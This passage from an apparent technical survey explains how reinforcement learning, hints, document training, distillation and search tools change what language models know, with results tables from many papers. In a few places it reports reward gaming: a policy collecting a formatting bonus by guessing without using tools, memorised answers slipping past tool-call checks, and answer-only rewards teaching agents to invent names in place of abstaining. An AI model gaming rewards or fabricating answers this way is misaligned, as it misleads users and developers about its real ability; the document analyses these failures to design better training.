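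In both sets of synthetic experiments, however, the model learned the parts from examples before it learned to combine them through reward. The name func_16 doesn't reveal that the function removes repeated letters, and Yuan and colleagues taught the model such meanings by supervised fine-tuning. They leave open whether it could also have learned them through reward. It might have, because the same function appears in thousands of problems and most of the 25 functions are common operations, such as reversing a string. The model would have had many chances to test a few likely meanings.

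Only one or two questions in a training set are likely to depend on the name of a particular award winner, and there may be a thousand plausible names.

Whether reward can teach a model an answer therefore depends on whether the model can derive it from what it already knows. If a model knows who directed a film and where that director was born, reward can teach it to connect the two facts and name the birthplace of the film's director, even if no training text ever linked the film to that place. Reward can't teach the model who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award if nothing else it knows points to Sugeno.

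## Training methods that raise a performance ceiling

Training with the same reward and data eventually stops helping. The policy may have nearly mastered the task, so that almost every rollout is correct and the advantages vanish. Or it may have reached its own ceiling, where it reliably answers every question it can answer at all but still gets many others wrong on every rollout.

Raising a policy's performance ceiling requires information that the reward doesn't contain, such as a hint, a document or a stronger model's solution. Harder questions are necessary when a policy has mastered its task, but at its ceiling they would only produce more groups without a correct rollout.

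### Telling the two ceilings apart

Suppose models A and B both answer correctly 60% of the time. A is always right on 60% of the questions and never right on the others, while B has a 60% chance of being right on each question. For groups of eight rollouts, the table compares A and B with a third model that has a 97% chance of being right on each question.

| | Model A | Model B | Model near the task's ceiling |
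|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| Pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| All-correct groups | 60% | 2% | 78% |
| All-wrong groups | 40% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| Groups with a training signal | 0% | 98% | 22% |

Model A is at its ceiling. Its pass@8 is no higher than its pass@1, so there are no further correct answers for the reward to reinforce. Model B has the same accuracy, but training with the existing reward could still raise its accuracy close to 100%.

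A developer should check three things before concluding that a model is like A. The first is whether the model gets some of the missed questions right at a larger *k*, in which case larger groups or longer training may be enough. The second is whether the answers in all-wrong groups are really wrong, since a faulty reference answer or an overly strict verifier produces the same pattern. The third is how high pass@k would be from guessing alone.

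### Reward and pass@16 on medical images

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, tested how far a model's starting pass@k limits what reward can achieve. They turned labelled medical images into multiple-choice questions and used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on questions about abdominal organs, tissue slides or retinal scans. They then repeated each run starting from OctoMed, a model already fine-tuned on medical data.

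Training with reward raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on the kind of image used in training, but its pass@16 before that training limited the gain. On other kinds of image, accuracy barely changed and pass@16 sometimes fell, especially when training started from the original model.

They also trained a simple classifier on the features from each model's image encoder. The table compares that classifier's accuracy for the original model with the accuracy of the models' own answers before this reward training.

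| Images | Classifier on the original model's features | Original model's answers | OctoMed's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 84.3% | 32.6% | 82.8% |
| Tissue slides | 89.1% | 26.5% | 64.5% |
| Abdominal organs | 85.3% | 14.4% | 18.7% |

The original model's encoder therefore captured much of the needed information, but the model couldn't use it to answer. Medical fine-tuning largely fixed this for the retinal scans but hardly helped with the organs.

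Pass@16 is a weak sign of knowledge on questions like these. Random guessing would pick the right option at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time with four options, as for the retinal scans, and 78% of the time with 11, as for the organs. A low pass@16 is more informative, because it means the model keeps choosing the same wrong options.

Jeddi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on related data when a model's pass@k is below a chosen target, and using reward once it is above. Following this rule, they trained OctoMed with reward on 8,000 medical image questions, and its average score over six test sets rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. This supports using reward on a model that is ready for it, but it doesn't test the fine-tuning step, which OctoMed's developers had already completed.

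### Hints on problems the model always fails

A hint is part of a solution added to the prompt during training so that some rollouts succeed. If a problem has a 0.1% success rate, a group of eight rollouts has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct one. A hint that raises the success rate to 30% increases that chance to 94%.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it almost never solved. They first tried methods that don't require a known solution to each problem.

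- They rewarded the model for making its word choices more random. The randomness grew out of control, and the model solved no more problems than with ordinary training.
- They rewarded pass@k directly. This can't help when no attempt succeeds, and larger values of *k* made the results worse.
- They mixed in easier problems, hoping that the skills would carry over. The model improved on the easy problems, but its progress on the hard ones levelled off lower than when it trained on hard problems alone.

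They then put the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt for some rollouts but not others. The model trained with these hints solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than one trained with standard reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16 without hints. On recent competition problems, it reached up to 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% before training. The higher pass@16 suggests that the ceiling rose, although in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models sometimes overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts.

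According to Qu and colleagues, training with hints improves attempts without them because the model learns to finish a solution from a point it couldn't reach alone. When it later reaches a similar point without the hint, it can continue from there.

Methods differ in how much they reveal and when. *GHPO* (2025) gives an example in which the model sees the first half of the reference solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts difficulty by changing the length of the revealed part, because the success rate nearly always rises as the model sees more. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals a small fraction only after every unaided rollout has failed, and keeps a guided rollout only if it beats all the unaided ones. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives hints only when a group has no signal.

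### Choosing the smallest useful hint

In *KnowRL: Boosting LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the least information that makes a problem solvable. Their method is unrelated to Ren and colleagues' *KnowRL*, which rewards true statements in the reasoning.

1. DeepSeek-R1 solves a problem and lists the mathematical principles that its solution needs.
2. A check removes details that would give the solution away.
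3. The researchers measure how often the model succeeds with different subsets of the principles, and use the best subset as the hint. Easy problems get no hint.

A smaller set of principles sometimes helped more than the full set. On eight sets of mathematics problems, before any reward training, using all the principles raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy only from 60.5% to 61.0%. The best subsets, which contained fewer than half as many principles, raised it to 63.9%. Some of that gain comes from the selection itself, because Yu and colleagues chose each subset by its score on the same problem.

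They then trained the model with these hints on 8,800 problems. Before training, it failed all eight attempts on 41.2% of the problems. Afterwards, it failed all eight on 13.0%, even without hints, and its average accuracy across all 8,800 rose from 22.4% to 64.3%. These were training problems, so the model might have memorised some solutions.

On the eight test sets, accuracy without hints rose from 60.5% to 70.1%, so the model kept much of its success when the hints were removed. But JustRL, a model of the same size trained with a simpler recipe, scored 68.6%. Most of the 9.6-point gain therefore seems achievable without these hints. With hints, test accuracy rose further to 74.2%, but choosing those hints required the answers to the test problems.

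### Whether success survives without the hint

A hint can restore the training signal without teaching anything useful. If it performs the difficult step, the policy may learn only how to use such hints. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this danger by the hint reliance of a correct solution:

log(probability of the solution with the hint) - log(probability of the same solution without it).

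Let *p*ₕ be the success rate with the hint, *p* the rate without it, and *ρ* the average reliance of the correct solutions. They prove that

*p* ≥ *p*ₕ × e^(-*ρ*).

If the policy succeeds half the time with a hint and *ρ* = 2, it must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. At *ρ* = 6, this minimum falls to 0.1%.

The result concerns the policy at the moment of sampling, so it doesn't prove that training will transfer. It also implies that low reliance is impossible on a problem far beyond the model. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, *ρ* must be at least ln 500, or 6.2. But Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the solution's length, so their method can still use hints on very hard problems. Over 1,000 tokens, 6.2 becomes 0.006 per token, which lowers the hint's score by only about 2%.

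A second model learns to write the hints. It is rewarded when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, and penalized when the attempts rely heavily on the hint. One problem asks for the path of an intersection point as a line segment slides along an axis. With the reliance penalty, the hint was 18 words long and suggested expressing the point in terms of a parameter, then eliminating the parameter. The model succeeded in 13% of its attempts. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up most of the algebra, and the model succeeded in 38%.

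The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, measured without hints. LUFFY, another method in the comparison, replaces one rollout in each group with a solution by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| LUFFY | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Learned hints, with the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

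The models learned more from the hints that produced fewer successes in training. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because each update with learned hints took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long, and that time could have gone to more rollouts in ordinary GRPO.

Hints work better for skills than for isolated facts. For the Rosenblatt question, a hint that the winner worked on fuzzy systems could help a model that already associates Sugeno with that field. A model without that association needs the name itself as the hint, and rewarding the correct answer then teaches it to copy a name from the prompt.

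### Putting documents into the weights

Continued pretraining can teach a model facts that none of its rollouts contain, by training it to predict the words of new documents. But learning to continue "The 2010 award went to" with "Michio Sugeno" doesn't guarantee that the model can answer "Who won in 2010?" or say what Sugeno won. Developers therefore restate each document in several ways, for example as questions and answers or as a list of its implications.

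A comparison in *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much restatement matters. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and then answered questions about them without seeing them. The columns show whether the model learned one passage at a time or many together.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
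| None | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
| Passages only | 33.5% | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Passages and the model's own restatements | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's restatements | 46.3% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 58.2% | 46.4% |
| Own restatements and the PaST method | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |

SEAL trains a model to write more useful restatements. PaST is Tang and colleagues' own method, which adds a skill learned from reward.

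The passages alone added at most 3.3 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's restatements added between 12.8 and 23.4 more. Since GPT-4.1 also knows many facts, its text might have contained some answers missing from the passages. The model's own restatements, which are cleaner evidence, added between 6.2 and 14.6 points.

Companies use continued pretraining on a far larger scale. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a report from ByteDance, describes a medical model trained on about 640 billion tokens, including 280 billion from licensed books and papers. Its developers built a tree of medical terms to find subjects the data covered poorly, such as rare diseases. The model scored 46.8% on RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, compared with 42.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the documents alone.

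### Training on retrieved text

*Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Reinforcement Learning from Augmented Generation (RLAG), a method that combines document training with a comparison between two answers.

1. Find passages relevant to a multiple-choice question.
2. Record which option the model considers most probable with the passages in the prompt, and which it considers most probable without them.
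3. Raise the probability of the passages themselves and of the option chosen with their help. Lower the probability of the option chosen without them.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

The training objective is log *σ*(*k* + *a* - *n* - *γ*), where *σ* is the logistic function and *γ* is a fixed margin. The other three terms are log-probabilities, each adjusted for length and weighted. The term *k* is for the passages, *a* is for the option chosen with the passages, and *n* is for the option chosen without them. If the two options are the same, only *k* of these three terms is used.

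RLAG avoids the usual limit on reward because the passages come from outside the policy. Raising their probability is much the same as continued pretraining on text relevant to the training questions. The objective uses no reference answer, so misleading passages would train the model to give wrong answers.

Nie and colleagues tested RLAG on events that happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could at best guess about them. They compared RLAG with continued pretraining and with supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

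| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Continued pretraining | 27.2% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | 34.6% | 35.8% | 27.2% |
| RLAG | 48.8% | 54.9% | 37.0% |

The test had only 162 questions, but RLAG's lead for Llama-3.1-8B was 31 questions, too many to be chance. The continued pretraining in this comparison used the documents without restatements, and the SQuAD results suggest that this makes it a weak baseline. On medical licensing questions, RLAG's lead over continued pretraining and fine-tuning was only 1.5 points for the same model, 34.8% against 33.3%.

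### Adding a recall skill to new knowledge

Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST) is based on the assumption that a model can store a document's facts and still fail to use them. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to recall them, but a separate run for every new batch of documents would be slow, so Tang and colleagues train the skill once and reuse it.

1. Fine-tune a model on a set of source documents.
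2. Train it with reward to answer questions about them without seeing them.
3. Subtract the weights after step 1 from the weights after step 2. The difference is the skill vector.
4. Fine-tune the original model on new documents and add the skill vector to its weights.

Repeating the first three steps with a second set of source documents gave the best results on single SQuAD passages, raising accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%. The gain shrank to 8.1 points with 200 passages and 5.8 with 2,067, where GPT-4.1's restatements did as well or slightly better without a skill vector. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's use of knowledge may limit accuracy more than the quality of the training text does, but their results with many passages don't clearly show which matters more.

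On documents averaging more than 21,000 tokens, PaST raised accuracy from 30.1% to 38.1%. The skill also carried over to software tools that the model knew only by name at test time. Applying the vector learned from film tools to 20 other categories raised the average success rate from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in every category.

The order of training matters. In tests by Tang and colleagues on ten long documents, the model scored 32.9% after document training alone. Adding the skill vector after document training raised the score to 44.6%, while adding it before gave 36.5%. Training on the new documents directly after reinforcement learning gave 30.3%, so learning the new text seems to have disrupted the skill.

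Reinforcement learning on the new documents reached 44.0% accuracy after 72 minutes per document on eight GPUs, and 46.2% after 91 minutes. PaST achieved nearly the same accuracy without reinforcement learning on those documents.

Tang and colleagues attribute the method's success to the directions in which the weights move. The changes from document training were almost at right angles to those from reward, so adding one should hardly disturb the other. Unrelated changes to millions of weights would usually be at right angles anyway, but the finding is more meaningful because two separate rounds of document training produced clearly correlated changes. This still doesn't show that the vector contains only a recall skill. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording, as with other rewards for factual answers. Adding the vector to a model that hasn't read the passages would help measure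 how much.

Documents can also supply the questions for reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts linked facts from a text, hides one name and has a language model turn the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question. The right name earns 6 points, and sound reasoning earns up to 1 more if the name is right. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 78.1% on agriculture, 68.5% on law and 83.0% on medicine, about three points above the best competing way of generating questions from documents. But the policy never reads the hidden name, so this method mostly improves its use of existing knowledge.

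### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning. In another version, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token. If the student is trained to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token, it can learn that a name like "Sugeno" is likely even if it never samples that name.

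Distillation from a teacher model can raise a performance ceiling that reinforcement learning can't. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@k at large *k*, but that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still outperformed its base model when both were given many attempts.

Training on good solutions doesn't help every model. Xia and colleagues found that LUFFY slightly beat GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, but left the smaller Llama-3.2-3B three points worse than before training. They suggest that R1's solutions were too unlike what the small model would write. Qu and colleagues report that distillation often limits later gains from reinforcement learning, which is one reason they use human solutions only as hints.

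Distillation can teach a student model facts only if the teacher model has the correct answers. It also passes on the teacher's mistakes, and a student that imitates confident answers to questions outside its knowledge may become confident in general.

### New facts can increase hallucination

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied that danger in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on closed-book questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its errors on other questions increased roughly linearly. Stopping training before the model had learned most of the new answers reduced these errors.

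A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example trains the model to state a name that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models answer unfamiliar questions in the way their unfamiliar training examples were answered. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" therefore teaches the model to admit ignorance on new unfamiliar questions too. This prevents the harm but doesn't teach the model the facts, and it can make the model too cautious, as R-Tuning did on school mathematics.

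Nie and colleagues found a related problem when they had GPT-4 Turbo judge the explanations that Llama-3.1-8B gave for its correct answers on a set of 117 bar-exam questions. Before training, 45 of its 46 correct answers had acceptable explanations. After supervised fine-tuning, 31 of 44 did, so the model got almost as many questions right but could justify fewer of its answers. After RLAG, 42 of 49 did, a higher share than after fine-tuning but lower than before training.

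Training on documents with restatements might do less harm than training on isolated questions and answers, because the documents connect a new name to things the model already knows. The accuracy gains from RLAG and PaST are on the new material, so they don't show whether the model makes more errors about everything else. A developer should therefore also test questions unrelated to the new documents, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

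### What each method needs and risks

| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Reference solutions that the model can build on | The model succeeds only with the hint |
| Continued pretraining with restatements | Documents and a model to restate them | Errors in the restatements, or damage to other abilities |
| RLAG | Documents and multiple-choice practice questions | Misleading passages reinforce wrong answers |
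| PaST | Documents, and one earlier reinforcement learning run with the same base model | Smaller gains when there are many documents |
| Distillation | A teacher that can do the task | The student copies errors, or can't learn from the teacher's style |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Reference answers | More hallucination on other questions |

When a model lacks a skill, hints are the natural choice if it can continue from part of a solution, and distillation if it can't. For missing facts, training on documents that restate them in varied ways has the clearest support, and reward can then improve recall. If the facts change often, the model's weights go out of date, so search at answer time is usually more practical.

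Training on new facts should come before training the model to abstain. Otherwise, the model may keep saying "I don't know" to questions it has since learned to answer. Another reason for this order is that, in Tang and colleagues' comparison, document training after reinforcement learning left the model worse than document training alone.

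## Search and retrieval for knowledge the model does not hold

With a search tool, reward can train a model to answer questions about facts it does not know. The model does not need to store a fact if it can write a useful query, recognise the answer in the results and report it. A policy that has never seen Sugeno's name can still search for "IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award 2010", because every word of that query comes from the question. If his name appears in the results, some rollouts will contain the right answer, and GRPO can reinforce them. The policy can also practise searching on every other training question.

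### Supplied documents and controlled search

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever runs once, usually with the question as the query, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The policy only has to read them and judge whether they are enough. Every rollout has the same passages, so if they lack the answer, the policy can't learn from reward to find it.

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent has to find the monarch (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the father's dynasty. A single search with the original question could easily miss the father because the question doesn't name him. Reward can improve such searches, but failures become harder to interpret because the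 policy may have searched badly or there may be no document that holds the answer.

### Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, introduced the method that many later search agents build on.

1. The policy reasons and then writes a query between two special markers.
2. A program runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the rollout.
3. The policy continues from there and can search again, up to a fixed limit.
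4. The final answer earns 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Nothing else earns a reward.

The update skips the inserted passages and trains the policy only on the words it wrote. Without this rule, training would also reinforce or discourage Wikipedia's text. Removing the rule lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%. With the rule, the policy isn't trained to reproduce the documents, so it will probably need to search again next time.

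The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 40.8 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Reward, no search | 53.9 | 20.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Supplied documents, no training | 58.5 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

The models in the second and fourth rows were both trained with reward, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of what search adds. Search adds 10 points on TriviaQA and 26 on PopQA, which has more facts that a small model lacks. The lead over the model supplied with documents is less informative, because that model had no training and exact match may understate its accuracy.

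The training algorithm mattered more than in the closed-book experiments. These results used PPO, and GRPO averaged only 35.0% from the same starting model. With the instruction-tuned version, GRPO did slightly better than PPO (39.6% against 38.5%), but Jin and colleagues saw its reward collapse in long runs.

### Three cases under an answer-only reward

Suppose eight rollouts search for the Rosenblatt winner, and only the final answer counts.

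In the first case, the right page exists. Three rollouts find it and name Sugeno. A fourth finds nothing useful but names him from memory or by luck, and the other four fail. All four correct rollouts get an advantage of +1. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, requires at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward, to exclude unsupported answers, but a memorised answer with two irrelevant searches still passes. *Rufus-Air* also had to remove a bonus for correct formatting, because the policy collected it by guessing without using any tools.

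In the second case, no rollout finds the page. Two abstain and six invent a name. Every reward is 0, so there is no update, even if some rollouts came much closer than others to finding the evidence.

In the third case, the page is wrong. The model repeats the false name in five rollouts, notices that another page disagrees and abstains in two, and ignores the documents and names Sugeno from memory in one. The rollout that names Sugeno gets +2.65, and the other seven, including the two abstentions, each get -0.38. The update therefore trains the model to favour memory over documents, which would be harmful on most other questions.

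| Behaviours that earn the same reward | Term that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Answering from the page, or searching and then answering from memory | Credit for cited evidence |
| Abstaining, or inventing a name | A reward for abstaining |
| Finding part of the evidence, or finding none | Credit for each search |
| Noticing that sources conflict, or repeating a false page | A reward for abstaining, with false pages in the training data |

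Credit for citations alone would make the third case worse, because the false page does support the false name.

The second case seems to have the predicted effect on real agents. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that *ReSearch* (2025) had trained as a search agent, using GRPO and a reward for correctness. Both models were allowed to say "I don't know". After training, correct answers rose from 41% to 51%, but abstentions fell from 19% to 4% and wrong answers rose from 40% to 45%. The test had only 80 questions, so the rise in wrong answers could be chance, but the fall in abstentions is less likely to be.

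### AWA-RL: an abstention reward for each question

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that answer-only rewards encourage models to make up answers when retrieval fails. Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining.

The abstention reward starts from 1 - *p*^*γ*, where *p* is how often an earlier version of the agent, trained without abstention, got the question right, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for abstaining.

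| Earlier success rate | Abstention reward, *γ* = 1 | Abstention reward, *γ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The average reward for an attempt is *p*, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the success rate is above 50% at *γ* = 1, or above about 25% at *γ* = 0.2. During training, a second term lowers the reward for abstaining towards -1 if the policy abstains more often than the success rates predict, and raises it towards 1 if the policy abstains less often. This adjustment should prevent the collapse that a fixed reward can cause.

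Zhang, Fan and colleagues measure success with RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct). With *C* correct answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, it simplifies to

RA-F1 = 2*C*/(*N* + *A*).

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises the score if *p* is more than half the current RA-F1. At a score of 0.58, guessing raises the score on average when *p* is above 0.29. RA-F1 therefore penalizes errors lightly, which suits a *γ* of 0.2.

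They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on searches by a stronger model. The table shows averages over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.2, fixed | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 0.553 |
| 0.6, fixed | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 0.550 |
| Adaptive, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.585 |
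| Adaptive, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 0.561 |

With *γ* = 0.2, precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 gave about as many errors but four points fewer correct answers, which is good evidence for adapting the reward to the question. The advantage nearly disappears for more cautious policies. If an error is penalized as much as a correct answer is rewarded, *γ* = 1 does better than *γ* = 0.2, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does about as well as *γ* = 1.

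Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the policy abstain on 99.9% of questions. GRPO's scaling probably contributed, because it can give a reward of 0.05 the same effect as a reward of 1. With *γ* = 0.2, the policy abstained on 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, compared with 49.3% when abstaining earned nothing.

AWA-RL also rewards citations. A judge model checks whether the cited documents contain every step towards the answer, and a penalty discourages citing everything. After scaling, the citation term has a weight of 3 and the answer term has a weight of 2. If the model cites nothing when it abstains but cites part of the evidence when it answers wrongly, the citation term could outweigh the reward for abstaining. The model should therefore be able to earn credit for the evidence it found even when it abstains.

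The training set had few clear examples of the second case, because Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed questions that the model failed in every trial rollout.

Liu and colleagues give "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 only when no rollout in the group is correct, much as *KARL* does without search. They keep this reward mostly off early in training. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this gave 44.8% correct answers and 16.8% abstentions. When they left the reward on throughout, correct answers fell to 37.8% and abstentions rose to 35.2%. If an agent can earn this reward without searching, it may not learn to search.

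### Rewarding cited evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge supplied documents. In half of the training examples, they replaced the supporting passages with related but unhelpful ones. The reward has three stages, and a response that fails one is not scored on the rest.

1. Correct formatting earns 0.5.
2. Correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient earns 1.
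3. If they are sufficient, the response earns more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer.

A response that correctly reports insufficient evidence earns 1.5, and any guess it adds earns nothing. If stage 3 adds an average of 1, claiming that the evidence is sufficient has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that it is sufficient is above one third, so the reward favours answering.

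These are the results for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. ARENA is another method that uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't cover missing evidence.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

GRACE's lead over the untrained model on unanswerable questions is 11 questions out of 204, so it may be due to chance. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, the rise from 42.2% to 74.9% is too large to be chance, although correct answers fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. ARENA's score on unanswerable questions dropped, as the guessing argument implies. Search-R1 recognised 47.5% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, but the comparison is unfair to it because it started from a different model and had only one turn.

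In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward web-search agents by breaking each question into single facts and checking whether the response names the people or things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the facts connect to the answer. A correct answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for supported facts, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Suppose two rollouts give correct answers with full support, two give correct answers without support, and four give wrong answers. Their advantages are +1.31, +0.63 and -0.97, respectively, so training still reinforces unsupported correct answers, but about half as strongly as supported ones. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 24.8% after training with this reward and 18.9% after training with an answer-only reward, when both versions had room for long searches.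 The model had scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning. The reward can't help when every answer is wrong, because supported facts then earn nothing.

### Crediting the search itself

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowGPO*, give credit for knowledge gained at each step.

1. A language model lists the facts needed to reach the reference answer.
2. After each search, a verifier marks which of these facts the results have established.
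3. Each search earns one point for every new fact.
4. GRPO's comparison then runs among searches that started with the same facts already established.

In the Burma example, suppose four searches start after the rollouts have identified the king, and only one finds his father. That search gets a step advantage of +1.73, and the others get -0.58. The step advantage counts for 30% of the total advantage and the answer's advantage for 70%, so the useful search still gets a total of +0.52 if every final answer is wrong. A page with a false name gets no reward, because the required facts come from the reference answer.

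The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B on four test sets.

| Training | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Then GRPO | 46.0% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Then KnowGPO, step weight 0 | 45.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Then KnowGPO, step weight 0.3 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 40.2% |

KnowGPO's formula reduces to ordinary GRPO when the step weight is zero, yet runs of the two differ by six points on Xbench-2510. The two-point gains on Xbench could therefore be noise. The gains of more than five points on the other two sets are more convincing.

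Huang and colleagues marked in advance which passages each question needs, then trained Qwen3-4B with extra reward for retrieving them. Adding the extra reward to the whole rollout raised average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) from 51.3 to 52.6 on seven question sets. Giving it only to the search that found the passage raised F1 to 54.3. The trained model found more evidence but was no better at using a given amount of it, so the gain came mostly from better searching.

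Both methods need information beyond the final answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* uses annotated passages. *KnowGPO* needs at least one successful search per question to build its list of facts, which excludes questions that no available agent can solve.

### Limits of search

Searching takes time and money, but a reward based only on the answer is the same whether the policy searches once or ten times. A fixed penalty per search would discourage necessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) therefore penalizes every search on questions that the policy can answer without help. On questions that need search, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. *Search-G1* (2026) similarly rewards direct answers when the policy doesn't need documents, and reliance on the retrieved evidence when it does.

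Unreliable sources are harder to deal with. Training on Wikipedia rarely exposes the policy to them, so it has little reason to learn to doubt what it retrieves. *EchoSpec* (2026) adds reworded copies of a false claim to the search results and reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning follow the repeated claim. A policy that judges a claim by how many pages repeat it would count five copies as five independent sources. *SOAR* (2026) rewards agents for keeping their claims consistent with their sources. This discourages invented evidence, but an agent can still earn the reward by repeating a false source. *SOAR* leaves deliberate misinformation to future work.

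For some questions, no document contains the answer, such as who will win an award next year or what was said in an unrecorded conversation. More searching only uses time and compute, so the reward has to make stopping better than continuing. An agent can't prove that no document exists, so it needs a threshold for giving up as well as one for answering.

Documents also can't replace every kind of expertise. A surgeon who has a manual with the steps of an operation still needs the judgement to notice when a patient needs a different one. GRACE's model still failed about a quarter of the answerable QASPER questions, even though the prompt contained the supporting passages.
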